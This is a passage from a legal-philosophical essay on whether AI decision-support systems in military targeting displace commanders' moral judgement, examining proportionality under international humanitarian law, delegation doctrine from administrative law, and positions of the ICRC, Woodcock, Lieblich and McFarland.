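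1. Dignity demands respect for people's capacity for moral choice.
2. IHL entrusts certain targeting decisions to people, as matters of moral and legal judgement.
3. Some uses of decision-support systems displace that judgement while leaving the person formally in charge.
4. Putting a person in that position over a matter of life and death fails to respect the capacity.

Therefore, some uses of decision-support systems fail to respect the dignity of the people who use them.

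Premise 1 requires only the modest view that dignity includes moral agency. Premise 2 is a claim about law, supported most obviously by the word "excessive" in the rule on proportionality. Premise 3 depends on both what counts as displacing someone's judgement and how people actually work with these systems. The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Since it covers only "some uses", harmless cases such as Version A do not refute it. Whoever puts the person in that position is responsible for the wrong. This might be a senior commander, the ministry that bought the system or the designers who chose what appears on the screen.

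The argument needs the legal premise because people have no general right to make grave decisions. They have a grievance when an institution makes them responsible for a judgement and then arranges the work so that they cannot make it, as with the juror who gets thirty seconds to reach a verdict. Premise 4 is that this is a failure of respect and not merely bad management. We can test this premise on simpler jobs.

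### The clerk

Suppose a city employs a clerk to confirm parking fines that software issues from camera recordings. The clerk stamps four hundred a day without looking at them. The job is dull and rather absurd, but few people would say that the city has violated the clerk's dignity. If they are right, the clerk's case must differ in some way from that of the commander in Version C.

One difference is that military decisions can kill people and parking fines do not, but high stakes alone are not enough to wrong the person using the system. When a hospital worker confirms that a machine has filled each syringe to the right level, hurried checks can endanger patients' lives. Yet a gauge could do the same check, so the arrangement has not displaced any moral judgement of the worker's.

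The argument also applies when no lives are at stake. Imagine a housing officer who signs eviction orders. The rules require the officer to weigh each family's hardship against the landlord's claim, but software recommends an outcome and a manager allows forty seconds for each case. The officer has much the same complaint as the commander, because the officer has to sign the order without a chance to make the required judgment.

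So premise 4 depends mainly on the displaced moral judgement. The life-and-death stakes make the wrong more serious but do not create it. This is a difficulty for the argument, because it now applies to many civilian offices too. Anyone who finds that absurd must reject premise 4 or hold that dignity is at stake only when a decision is serious enough. It seems more natural to say that the housing officer has a smaller grievance of the same kind.

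### The volunteer

If a captain knows exactly how the desk in Version C works, has other postings to choose from, can leave at any time, and asks for the job, the captain's consent removes much of the complaint. Superiors who explain the work honestly and wait for an answer have treated the captain as someone capable of moral choice, which, according to premise 4, they fail to do.

The captain can consent to the risk of later regret, but cannot waive the civilians' claim that someone weigh their lives, just as a surgeon cannot agree on a patient's behalf to operate blindfolded. The arrangement therefore wrongs the civilians even if the captain consents, but this does not show that it wrongs the captain, which is what the argument needs to establish.

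A Kantian can find a wrong even when the user is a fully informed volunteer, by appealing to duties to oneself. The formula of humanity covers humanity in one's own person, so people may not treat their own moral agency as something to trade away. Saxon is open to this approach and would limit delegation to autonomous weapons even if the limits are paternalistic. Anyone who does not believe in duties to oneself should conclude that nobody has wronged the volunteer.

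Few real operators are in the captain's position. Recruits volunteer for an army, not for a particular posting, and most cannot refuse a posting just because they dislike its pace.

### The operator who would rather not decide

Other operators never asked for the job but are glad to let the machine decide. Saxon takes this wish seriously. Decisions about who lives and dies can leave soldiers with memories they spend years trying to suppress, and this trauma sometimes leads to revenge and brutality. Autonomous technology might spare them some of it. But Saxon replies that dignity involves more than the absence of suffering, and that reflecting on one's actions is a significant part of human life. An operator might fairly object that there are better things to reflect on than decisions about killing.

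An operator who would rather not judge, and who asks for another post so that somebody willing can take over, has made a moral choice, and superiors respect it by agreeing. An operator who instead stays and approves whatever arrives does feel relief, but still has the duty to judge and still signs the orders. Superiors who know this and find it convenient are using the operator's signature without wanting the judgement it stands for.

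Deferring to a machine can also be a use of one's own judgement. Saxon cites the military ethicist Dan Zupan's suggestion that soldiers who suspend their private judgement of others may be showing moral humility, because they accept that they could be mistaken. An operator who has repeatedly seen the software estimate blast damage better than any colleague has good reason to accept its figure. But this defence requires some grounds for trust, so it does not cover an operator who approves a recommendation because there is no time to find out whether the software handles such cases well.

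Necessity also limits premise 4, since superiors do not show disrespect when an enemy offensive forces the pace on them. The premise is therefore defensible only if whoever set up the arrangement could reasonably have avoided it and the person at the desk did not accept it freely, with a real chance to refuse. Even with these limits, it applies to Version C when the pace comes from a daily quota of strikes or a wish to save on staff.

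### Wrongs to operators and wrongs to targets

In *Fighting Machines*, Saxon writes that "we must choose between different dignities", meaning human life in the short term and moral agency in the long term. Ferl replies that the two cannot be separated, because operators' blind reliance on flawed and biased data violates both the victims' dignity and the operators' own moral agency. Ferl may well be right about what usually happens, but the two wrongs have different conditions, and either can occur alone.

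Suppose the commander in Version C approves the attack on the house without having had time to read the file, and the house turns out to have been empty for a month. Nobody was inside to be wronged, but the commander had a report of six civilians there and approved their deaths without any chance to consider them. If premise 4 is true, the superiors who set the pace wronged the commander just as much as if the report had been correct.

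In Version B, the commander has all day to decide, good analysts and a candid legal adviser. Suppose the commander concludes that killing the six civilians would be excessive, but orders the attack anyway to avenge a friend. The commander has committed a crime and terribly wronged the victims, but nobody has interfered with the commander's moral agency.

Evidence of one wrong is therefore not evidence of the other. Civilian deaths do not show that operators lacked the chance to judge, and operators who feel they have no real say may still be approving lawful targets. The two wrongs also need different remedies. Better sensors might prevent almost all misidentification of houses, but a commander could still have only six minutes to review each one.

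## What the law asks a commander to judge

Six minutes for each house is too little only if the law requires a judgement that takes longer. Proportionality is the best test of premise 2, that IHL leaves certain targeting decisions to people's judgement, because the treaty does not define "excessive".

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A *rule* attaches a result to facts that anyone can check. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a camera can apply it. A *standard* requires conduct to have a certain quality, such as due care in driving, and someone has to judge whether a particular act has it. Driving at 40 kilometres an hour may be careful on a dry, empty road and reckless outside a school at the end of the school day. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they ignore some important differences between cases. Standards can take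 those differences into account, but they leave people less sure what is allowed.

In the law of targeting, the ban on directing attacks against civilians works much like a rule. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models choose targets in simulated conflicts, counts any strike on a purely civilian target as an apparent breach. It counts strikes on infrastructure with both civilian and military uses separately, because their legality depends on proportionality and precautions. This second count shows how often a model chose such targets, but not which strikes would have been unlawful.

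The form of a law may matter less in practice than lawyers suppose. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 US federal judges a fictitious car accident case, partly to test whether rules constrain judges more than standards do. They found only weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions.

Proportionality is a standard rather than a rule because it compares things that have no common unit. A rule could prohibit every attack in which the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed multiple of the military advantage, but someone would first have to decide how many lives a unit of advantage is worth, and no treaty specifies that. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, gave two easy examples. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance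 is that people there knit socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing nearby is not enough to prohibit an attack on an ammunition dump. Most cases lie between these. For them, the committee listed several unresolved questions: what relative values to give to advantage and harm, what to include in each total, over what time and area to measure them, and how much danger commanders must accept for their own forces to spare civilians.

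Commanders also have to make the comparison before the attack, with the information reasonably available to them. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, legality depends on an honest evaluation of what they knew when they planned the attack, not on hindsight. In one incident in the ICTY review, on 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia just as a passenger train was approaching. NATO's supreme commander in Europe said that the pilot saw the train less than a second before impact, too late to divert the bomb. If nobody could have expected the train, its presence does not count against the first launch. But the pilot then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and that bomb hit the train too. By then the pilot knew about the train, so the second launch was a separate decision made with that knowledge. At least ten people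 died. The committee concluded that no incident in the campaign required a criminal investigation, although a German critic's technical report disputed that the crew had so little time.

### The reasonable military commander

The ICRC accepts that judging whether harm is "excessive" is partly subjective. Its commentary on the Additional Protocols allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and appeals to their common sense and good faith. The prohibition would have little effect, however, if all commanders could decide for themselves what "excessive" means. The ICTY committee suggested a limit by saying that the relative values given to military advantage and civilian injury must be those of a "reasonable military commander". It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same values. It also expected commanders with different doctrines,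 combat experience and national histories to disagree in close cases, but to agree in many others that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

Wright, a former legal adviser to a US commanding general in Iraq, calls the test "subjective-objective". It starts from what the commander actually knew or could reasonably have found out, but the conclusion must be one that a competent commander could have reached from that information. A commander who honestly believes that the lives of enemy villagers count for nothing still fails the test.

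According to van den Boogaard's *Proportionality in international humanitarian law* (2019), reasonable commanders may differ about proportionality without any of them breaking the law. International humanitarian law allows them less latitude than criminal law does. The statute of the International Criminal Court punishes only "clearly excessive" harm, so a commander can violate humanitarian law without committing that crime.

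Even so, the zone may be very wide. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably people apply the principle. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The experts and officers, unlike the general public, responded well to the relevant factors and understood the principle in the abstract. But they did not agree on how much harm was excessive, and the Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than the Americans did. One of the researchers, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, had hoped that experts would help find a coefficient like k, but they could not.

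This finding complicates the case for leaving the judgement to commanders. If two competent officers would decide differently about the same house, the lives of the six civilians depend on who is on duty, and more consistent guidance might well be an improvement, even if it came from a machine. But the finding also means that the law does not settle the close cases, so whoever decides them is making a choice and cannot claim to have merely applied the law.

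### Woodcock's argument

Taylor Woodcock, an international lawyer, argued in 2023 that systems which recommend whether an attack is proportionate are not fit for purpose. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The law requires a judgement of proportionality that is contextual, qualitative and value-laden.
2. The output of a machine-learning model is none of these things.
3. The output therefore differs in kind from the judgement that the law requires, and cannot properly support it.
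4. Commanders who rely on such output change the nature of the assessment and displace the human part in it.

Woodcock uses "human agency" to mean people's involvement in a practice, here legal reasoning, so the argument does not depend on any view of dignity. The argument's first step supports premise 2. The other steps concern the machine, and Woodcock mainly had in mind a model that learns patterns from past data and returns a probability that a new attack is proportionate. Today's language models can read a description of a case and reason about it in words, which affects step 2.

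Woodcock argues that a statistical model compares each case with patterns in its training data instead of judging it on its own terms, so it may pick up a correlation that has no legal relevance. A commander knows that the clinic next door matters and the colour of the roof does not, but a language model can make that distinction too. If it is told that the family leaves at dusk, that the enemy commander has a capable deputy, and that the only road to the hospital runs past the house, it can explain how each fact affects the assessment and revise its answer when one of them changes. People also judge new cases partly by comparing them with old ones.

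A weaker objection about context still holds, because someone has to supply the facts, and the decisive one may be something nobody thought to record. There is also no large body of settled cases for training or testing a model. A sample question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of language models' safety in military settings, describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

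Contrasting qualitative judgement with quantitative models confuses how a system works with what it produces. A language model computes with numbers, but it can produce an argument in ordinary prose. Woodcock's better point is that officers learn what is reasonable through shared training, experience and professional culture, and that their continuing decisions give the standard its content.

A model might learn to predict a shared practice. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, investigates whether AI can predict ordinary people's judgements of reasonableness, such as what speed to drive on a busy street. A model that could do this for commanders would provide relevant evidence, since the legal test refers to what a reasonable commander would conclude. But given how much the officers in the experiment disagreed, an accurate prediction about the house might be that 60 per cent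 of commanders would attack and 40 per cent would not, and the commander would still have to decide. If all commanders followed the predicted majority, the model would soon be predicting the effects of its own earlier predictions.

Models may also weigh the same considerations differently from people. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and was not swayed by a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant, while the judges did the opposite. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture by Posner, describes this as a contrast between "formalist" and "realist" judging. GPT-4o is now an old model. Ignoring sympathy is usually a virtue in a judge, but a commander judging proportionality has few precedents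 to follow and must give weight to the civilians an attack may harm.

Woodcock's last contrast is that humans can value life from their own experience as beings who feel and will die, whereas machines, in Heyns's phrase, "lack morality and mortality". Woodcock also cites the Martens Clause, a treaty provision under which the "principles of humanity" protect people in cases that no treaty covers. But the law does not require commanders to have any particular feelings or, as Woodcock accepts, to hold any particular ethical theory. A commander who feels nothing for the six civilians, but gives their deaths full weight and calls off the attack, has complied with the law.

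*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), an article about using language models to interpret legal texts, suggests a sounder version of the objection. It argues that any human or computer can put words on a page, but that a legitimate act of legal interpretation takes something more. A legitimate proportionality judgment might require a person bound by the law to reach the conclusion and take responsibility for it. Better models would not meet that requirement, so the objection does not weaken as they improve.

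This version of the objection, however, supports a narrower conclusion than Woodcock's. It applies when a recommendation replaces the commander's own conclusion. A legal adviser's opinion is not the commander's decision either, and nobody thinks legal advisers are unfit for purpose. In Version B, the commander has plenty of time and can treat the recommendation as an argument to check for mistakes.

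Woodcock also has doubts about systems that only supply information, because they may be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, reproduce the biases in their data and give no usable explanation of their output. Biased data could distort the estimate of six civilians, for example. Critics of some past drone campaigns objected that attackers treated men of a certain age carrying arms in a certain area as targets, without other evidence that they were taking part in the fighting. A model trained on records of such a campaign might leave two young men out of the count, so the commander would see four civilians instead of six. That count would include a legal conclusion about who is a civilian, even though it would look like a fact.

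### From hamlet scores to casualty thresholds

Armies relied heavily on numbers long before they had AI. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that AI systems continue a military trend of translating complex legal and ethical judgements into numerical thresholds and statistical models.

An early case is the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used in Vietnam to measure its progress in pacifying the countryside. It scored hamlets on factors such as enemy presence and government control. Much of the input was subjective and people manipulated some of the data, so the scores misrepresented local conditions. The mistake of disregarding whatever is hard to measure became known as the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary of the time.

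In the same era, US planners began to estimate "collateral damage", at first mainly damage to infrastructure and later civilian deaths. After 2001, their tools included a program nicknamed Bugsplat and a reference table of how many people were likely to be in a target area. Such models often omit secondary explosions and longer-term effects, such as deaths in a hospital that has lost its electricity. A commander given an estimate of six deaths may not know that it counts only people the bomb would kill directly.

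Casualty estimates made it possible to set a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, the number of expected civilian deaths that a commander may accept without approval from a higher level. The United States introduced these values in 2011, sometimes setting them at zero, and had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. Dorsey quotes an Israeli source who told *+972 Magazine* that in Gaza the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, with 20 civilian deaths as collateral damage, "even without special permission".

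In law, a cut-off value determines only who has to approve an attack. If the cut-off is five, the attack on the house must go to a higher commander, and if it is 20, the commander can approve it alone. In both cases the attack is unlawful if six deaths would be excessive. Dorsey fears that people come to see an attack as acceptable because it falls below the cut-off. Whether they do is an empirical question, but they have a clear incentive to when approval is quick below the cut-off and slow above it. The objection is much stronger against a cut-off of 20 than against one of zero, which sends every attack with an expected civilian death to a more senior commander for a second judgement.

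Some people who think proportionality is a matter of judgement would still use numbers or grades to guide it. Wright suggests that armed forces could class two to four expected civilian casualties as "moderate" and five or more as "substantial". Van den Boogaard prefers five grades for both harm and advantage, from "marginal" to "massive", and thinks sophisticated militaries could develop guidelines for assigning them. The grades would be "guiding, not authorising", and commanders would still need to apply common sense to the circumstances. This seems a fair compromise when commanders have time to do so. Van den Boogaard admits that the method may be useless when operations move too fast for elaborate planning, which is also when commanders would be most tempted to rely on a ready-made grade.

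### Limits programmed in advance

Some international lawyers think software could go further and apply the limits itself. Marco Sassóli has suggested that, as technology advances, it may be possible to develop criteria for proportionality and program them into autonomous weapons. Michael Schmitt has proposed conservative limits on civilian harm, which people could adjust to the circumstances. A staff might, for example, allow no more than one expected civilian death in an attack on a tank, even though the law would sometimes allow more.

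The proposal relies on IHL prohibiting excessive attacks without requiring anyone to carry out attacks that are not excessive. A limit that is too strict therefore does not violate the proportionality rule, and software could safely use such a limit to refuse an attack without anyone having to weigh the particular case.

A limit that makes *approval* safe is harder to find. Van den Boogaard argues that when the expected advantage is only marginal, even marginal civilian harm is likely to be excessive, because the law counts only a "concrete and direct" advantage. Destroying a tank may save a battalion if the tank is about to break through a defensive line, but it may achieve almost nothing if the enemy is towing the tank away for repairs a few hours before a ceasefire. In the second case, one civilian death could be too many. Only a limit of zero avoids this problem for every target. With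 any higher limit, someone has to keep track of each target's value as the battle changes.

Programmed limits also do not remove the need to judge whether civilian harm is excessive. Officers who decide that a tank is worth one civilian life make that judgement earlier, knowing nothing about the people at risk. This may be better for civilians if the officers are careful and the commander in the field is tired or angry. But it leaves the commander less of the judgement that premise 2 attributes to people on the spot.

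### The house, question by question

Van den Boogaard divides the assessment into four steps. The commander assesses the expected harm and the advantage, assigns a value to each, compares the values and decides. In the case of the house, most of what software can do belongs to the first step.

| Question | Kind of question | What could show that the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the enemy use the house for meetings? | Fact, with a probability of 0.87 | A search of the house |
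| Is the enemy commander there now? | Fact, still unknown | Surveillance or an informant |
| Are the six people civilians? | Fact and legal classification | Evidence of what each of them does |
| How many of them would the bomb kill? | Estimate | A count afterwards, or the model's record over many attacks |
| How badly would the enemy fight without this commander? | Estimate | Later events |
| How much would that help the operation? | Estimate and judgement | A closer look at the plan and its aims |
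| Would the deaths be excessive? | Judgement of excess | Only a better argument |

The staff reach the last question only if the presumption in Article 52(3) does not protect the house and they still expect civilian deaths after taking precautions.

Suppose they accept the house as a military objective and think there is an even chance that the enemy commander is inside if it is a meeting place. A large bomb would then have at most a 0.87 × 0.5, or about 44 per cent, chance of killing him. A smaller bomb would kill two civilians instead of six, but it would kill the commander only four times out of five if he were inside, so its chance of killing him is at most about 35 per cent. Van den Boogaard counts the probability of success as a separate factor in proportionality. He cites the US attempts to kill Saddam Hussein in 2003, when the possible advantage was great but the attackers knew their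 information was very unreliable.

A good system could produce all these figures faster than the staff, and perhaps more accurately. The commander would then know that the larger bomb adds nine percentage points to the chance of success and kills four more people. No further calculation shows whether the better chance justifies those deaths, or whether two deaths would already be too many. The harm from the larger bomb is "substantial" on Wright's suggested scale, but that label does not settle the question either. When the system in Version B classes the attack as proportionate, it answers the last question in the table and makes that answer look like the others.

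### A judgement or a lawful result

Suppose a commander tosses a coin to decide whether to attack a house, and the attack turns out to be one that any reasonable commander would have approved. The attack itself does not breach Article 51(5)(b). If only results matter legally, the commander has done nothing wrong, and it should not matter whether the decision came from a person, a coin or a computer. The international lawyer Eric Talbot Jensen argues along these lines that the law does not require human judgement.

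Article 57 makes this view difficult to accept. Besides verifying the target, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must refrain from deciding to launch one that may be expected to cause excessive harm. To comply, someone has to estimate the harm and compare it with the advantage. The commander with the coin did neither, and so failed in these duties even though the attack was proportionate. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute similarly argues that, since experts cannot agree on numbers, applying proportionality should focus on what the armed forces do before deciding to attack and on how they investigate the harm afterwards.

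*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical sequel to the experiment with experts and officers, goes further and suggests that we view proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from a person's character. We might then ask whether the commander decided as a just and humane officer would. This would make human judgement indispensable, but it is a proposal, not a description of existing law. It also does little to protect the people in the house if two humane officers can disagree about them.

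The law requires a limited moral judgement. Commanders have to decide whether six deaths are too many for a given military advantage, but not whether the war is just. They cannot make that decision without giving some weight to the lives of strangers, so Premise 2 is true of approving an attack that will probably kill civilians. It applies much less to an attack on a lone tank in a desert, where there are no civilians to weigh against the advantage, or to the question of whether a house is a meeting place, which is mostly a matter of evidence.

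Article 57 does not specify how much of the weighing a commander may leave to others. The same problem has arisen in administrative law, when officials sign decisions that someone else has made.

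## When relying on a system becomes delegation

In *Lavender and Son v Minister of Housing* (1970), which is unrelated to the Israeli system called Lavender, an English court quashed the housing minister's refusal to let a company dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister was responsible for the decision but had a policy of refusing such requests unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused. The court held that the housing minister had in effect let a colleague make the decision.

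The housing minister had full power to decide otherwise, as the commander does in all three versions of the house example. Under premise 3, a system can still displace the judgement of someone in that position. But ministers and commanders are allowed to take advice, so the premise needs an account of when taking advice becomes handing over the decision.

### Four relations to advice

Suppose the question is whether the six deaths in the house would be excessive, and the commander has received advice that bears on it. The commander can treat the advice in four ways:

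- **Using it as evidence** means drawing one's own conclusion from what the advice indicates about the facts. The commander sees the estimate of six civilians, notices that it relies on last week's phone data, and sends a drone to look again.
- **Giving it weight** means treating the adviser's conclusion as one reason, among others, to reach the same conclusion. A commander who thought the deaths acceptable learns that a trusted legal adviser disagrees, and goes through the case again. The commander may still disagree at the end.
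- **Deferring** means adopting the adviser's answer whether or not one agrees with it. *On the pluralist critique of authority* (2023) describes obedience to legitimate law in these terms.
- **Delegating** means letting another person or a system settle a question that it was one's own job to settle.

Evidence, weight and deference differ in how much the adviser's answer counts. Delegation also depends on who was responsible for answering the question. A commander who defers to an engineer about a bomb's blast radius has delegated nothing, because commanders aren't expected to calculate it themselves. If premise 2 is right, a commander who defers in the same way about whether the deaths are excessive has delegated that question. A commander can also delegate without hearing the advice, for example by ordering staff to approve every target the system classes as proportionate.

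Delegation is often legitimate. English law has long allowed civil servants to decide in a minister's name, and generals leave decisions about many attacks to their subordinates. In those cases, another person then has to make the decision.

In Version A, the system does not assess proportionality, so the commander cannot delegate that question to it. The staff could still delegate other questions. If they treat every house scored above 0.8 as a military objective, they have let the cutoff determine how much doubt is enough to protect a house under Article 52(3), which is a legal question.

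Version B is compatible with all four relations. One commander reads the system's reasons, finds that they leave out the family next door, and rejects the recommendation. Another has all afternoon to review the reasons but signs on seeing the word "proportionate", and so delegates the judgment of proportionality to the system.

In Version C, whether the team delegates decisions to the system depends on what it does with the houses it has no time to examine. It delegates to the system only if it approves those houses without examining them. It could instead leave them alone, which delegates nothing, or pass them to another team, which delegates the decisions to people who have time to judge. The pace therefore forces the team to delegate to the system only when superiors have ruled out the other two options.

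### Advice from people

Commanders can rely on people in the same ways. An intelligence officer reports that the house is a meeting place, and the commander believes it without reading the intercepts. A legal adviser says that six deaths would not be excessive. If the commander would have signed anything the adviser approved, the commander has delegated that judgment as completely as someone who signs whatever the system recommends.

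Deferring to a legal adviser differs from deferring to software because the civilians still get a judgement from somebody who owes them one. The law binds the adviser as well as the commander, and the adviser has presumably thought about the six people and can explain the conclusion. Human mistakes also vary from one officer to the next, whereas a faulty model may make the same mistake about every house in the town. Software does have the advantage that a staff can measure its accuracy over thousands of cases, which it can rarely do for an intelligence officer.

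The two arrangements, however, affect the commander's own moral agency in much the same way. If it wrongs commanders to make them rubber-stamp software's recommendations, it also wrongs them to make them rubber-stamp lawyers' advice. The objection is therefore not specific to AI, though AI may make the situation far more common.

### Binding discretion in advance

The most developed legal argument against handing over targeting decisions comes from two Israeli international lawyers, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*. It concerns autonomous weapons and borrows from administrative law. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a presentation to government experts in Geneva, set it out roughly as follows:

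1. Modern war is an exercise of executive power over individuals. Older law, such as the Lieber Code of 1863, treated enemy citizens as part of a hostile collective. But most wars now set advanced armies against armed groups in failing states, where the attacker decides civilians' fate and may be the only party able to protect them.
2. Executive power carries a duty to exercise discretion. Officials must consider each decision in the light of the law's purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Lieblich finds the same duty in Article 57, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians.
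3. Officials therefore may not bind their discretion in advance. Doing so fails to respect the individual, whose case nobody considers, and it leads to bad decisions in the long run, because nobody can foresee every complicated situation.
4. In an attack, the duty lasts until the final moment before someone pulls the trigger.
5. An autonomous weapon follows algorithms that people wrote beforehand, and it lacks the "metacognition", or ability to reflect on its own thinking, that real discretion requires. Deploying one therefore binds the commander's discretion in advance.
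6. So autonomous weapons may not make final decisions to kill, even if their immediate results are good.

Lieblich answers several objections. Programmers may exercise discretion, but they do so at the wrong time. A weapon whose actions the deploying commander can foresee exactly is too simple to meet the law's complex standards. A weapon designed to freeze in difficult situations would need discretion to recognise them. A soldier who fires a bullet cannot reconsider either, but the bullet lands almost at once. Landmines do wait for their victims, and Lieblich suggests that this may be what is wrong with them. But commanders know that mines are stupid and tend to be careful with them, whereas they are tempted to treat a sophisticated weapon's apparent discretion as a substitute for their own.

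Step 1 is doubtful as a generalisation, because the war in Ukraine is between two states with large conventional armies. The argument hardly depends on it, though, since Article 57 requires constant care in every international armed conflict to which the Protocol applies.

Step 3 is too strong as it stands. Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971) for the rule that officials may not bind their own discretion. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, and the ministry refused a grant because its policy was to pay nothing for items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that a ministry could follow a policy as precise as a rule if it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By analogy, a staff may use a fixed threshold if somebody still looks for exceptions. The people in the house cannot present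 their case to the staff, so the staff would have to look for exceptions unprompted.

### Systems that only advise

Lieblich wants human beings to make the final decision when lives are at stake, and with a decision-support system they formally do. The software cannot bind the commander's discretion, but the commander can do so by resolving in the morning to approve whatever the system recommends that day. The commander has then decided about the house before hearing of it. The argument therefore applies to decision support only when people use it this way. It covers the eight houses in Version C if the commander approves them without reading about them, but it does not cover a recommendation that the commander examines.

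However, it only partly supports the dignity argument. Lieblich means the dignity of the person under attack, who deserves individual consideration. This helps explain what it means to displace a judgement, which premise 3 depends on, but it does not show that the displacement wrongs the commander.

Step 5 is less convincing now, because "pre-programmed" poorly describes a language model that can criticise its own draft conclusion and flag a case as unusual. Lieblich allowed for this possibility by limiting the conclusion to machines that cannot exercise true discretion. If reconsidering a case is enough for discretion, the worry about rigid decisions becomes a question of how well a given model performs. If only human beings can have true discretion by definition, the argument assumes its conclusion. It would then be one of the critiques that Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human”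 in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges as anthropocentric, meaning that they object to machines for not being human.

The gravel case suggests a better version of the argument, one that would hold however much the models improve. The agriculture minister was able to reflect and reconsider, but the court still quashed the decision because Parliament had given the power to make it to someone else. A capable delegate may make delegation safer, but the person who was supposed to decide still hasn't done so.

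### The ICRC and the human duty to decide

The ICRC also bases its position on who has the duty. Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) maintains that people must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out, and cannot delegate this to machine processes. In the ICRC's view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must decide whether an object is a military objective and whether the technical processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

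That paper leaves out decision-support systems, but the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025 covers them. The ICRC accepts that such systems may help to protect civilians, for instance by gathering information about where they are. It also says that the systems' outputs "can inform but must not displace" legal determinations, and it calls someone who launches an attack solely because of an output "a human rubber stamp". On the ICRC's blog in 2024, Zhou and Greipl urged particular caution about systems that recommend courses of action. In a 2025 post about detention on the same blog, Hackett and Comninos wrote that human beings must make legal determinations because the law imposes its obligations on them and on the states or armed groups they represent.

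This reason is not quite enough, because being bound by a law does not generally mean having to work out its application oneself. Tax law, for example, requires taxpayers to file a correct return, but they may hand everything to an accountant and sign the return without understanding it, as long as they remain liable for errors. The ICRC must also show that this particular duty includes making the judgement. Article 57 establishes this, which is why the commander who tossed a coin was at fault.

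The ICRC also recommends that nobody use an output as the only basis for a legal assessment, and that users check it against all other reasonably available information. This is good advice about evidence, but it does not prevent delegation. A commander might see that three systems all recommend an attack and approve it without thinking about the six people. Another might have facts from only one system but spend an hour deciding whether they justify the attack. This second commander may be badly informed, but has not delegated the decision.

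The ICRC's view is authoritative but does not bind states. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote that states and experts disagree about how much human involvement IHL requires in the use of autonomous weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General were still calling for a binding agreement on such weapons.

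### Deployment as a human judgement

Tim McFarland, an Australian legal scholar, denies that armies hand decisions to machines. In *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog that does not represent the organisation's position, he argues that an autonomous weapon is a computer running software that people wrote. He describes the choice to use one as a choice between a decision that a person makes "live" and a decision process that people defined earlier. In his view, people still make the decision to attack, although it may become more like a policy that covers many possible targets at once. In *Understanding AI and autonomy* (2021), McFarland and Galliott also challenge the argument against "killer robots" based on meaningful human control.

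McFarland is right that the system is not a second commander. Saying that a system "takes over" a decision can make its users and designers seem less responsible than they are. Deploying a system can also involve judgement. A naval officer who checks that no airliner is due before switching on a ship's missile defences has thought about what they might hit and has good reason to let them fire without further approval. Few would say that this officer has given up moral agency.

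But calling the decision "human" doesn't specify which human made it. Engineers who set a threshold two years ago in another country used human judgement, which may have been excellent, but they knew nothing about the house. A commander who relies on that threshold today is still letting others decide whether to attack this house. In the gravel case, too, everyone involved in the decision was human. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* similarly maintains that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control during a specific attack.

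McFarland's description also suits older software better than machine learning. Developers choose a language model's training data and test its behaviour, but nobody writes out the process by which it classes an attack as proportionate. When a reader raised the problem of machines that learn, McFarland replied that developers would have to constrain them to guarantee that whatever they learned was consistent with the law. No one can guarantee that for a judgement on which competent officers disagree.

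A policy-like decision works best when the cases it covers are alike in the ways that matter. Missiles approaching a warship are roughly alike in this sense, but houses in a town plainly are not. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) considers "advance control directives", by which people would authorise a system's actions in advance. The phrase recalls the advance directives that patients use to refuse treatment. However, a patient who misjudges the future bears most of the consequences, whereas strangers bear the consequences of a commander's directive.

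McFarland's later work is closer to the ICRC's position than the 2018 blog post suggests. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), McFarland holds that responsible people must keep the practical ability to meet their legal obligations, which requires enough information about the attack and enough power to change what the weapon does. In the 2018 post, McFarland also allows that arguments from dignity, if persuasive, might justify a separate requirement for minimum human involvement. A supporter of the dignity argument can therefore accept most of what McFarland writes about control.

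### Following a better judge

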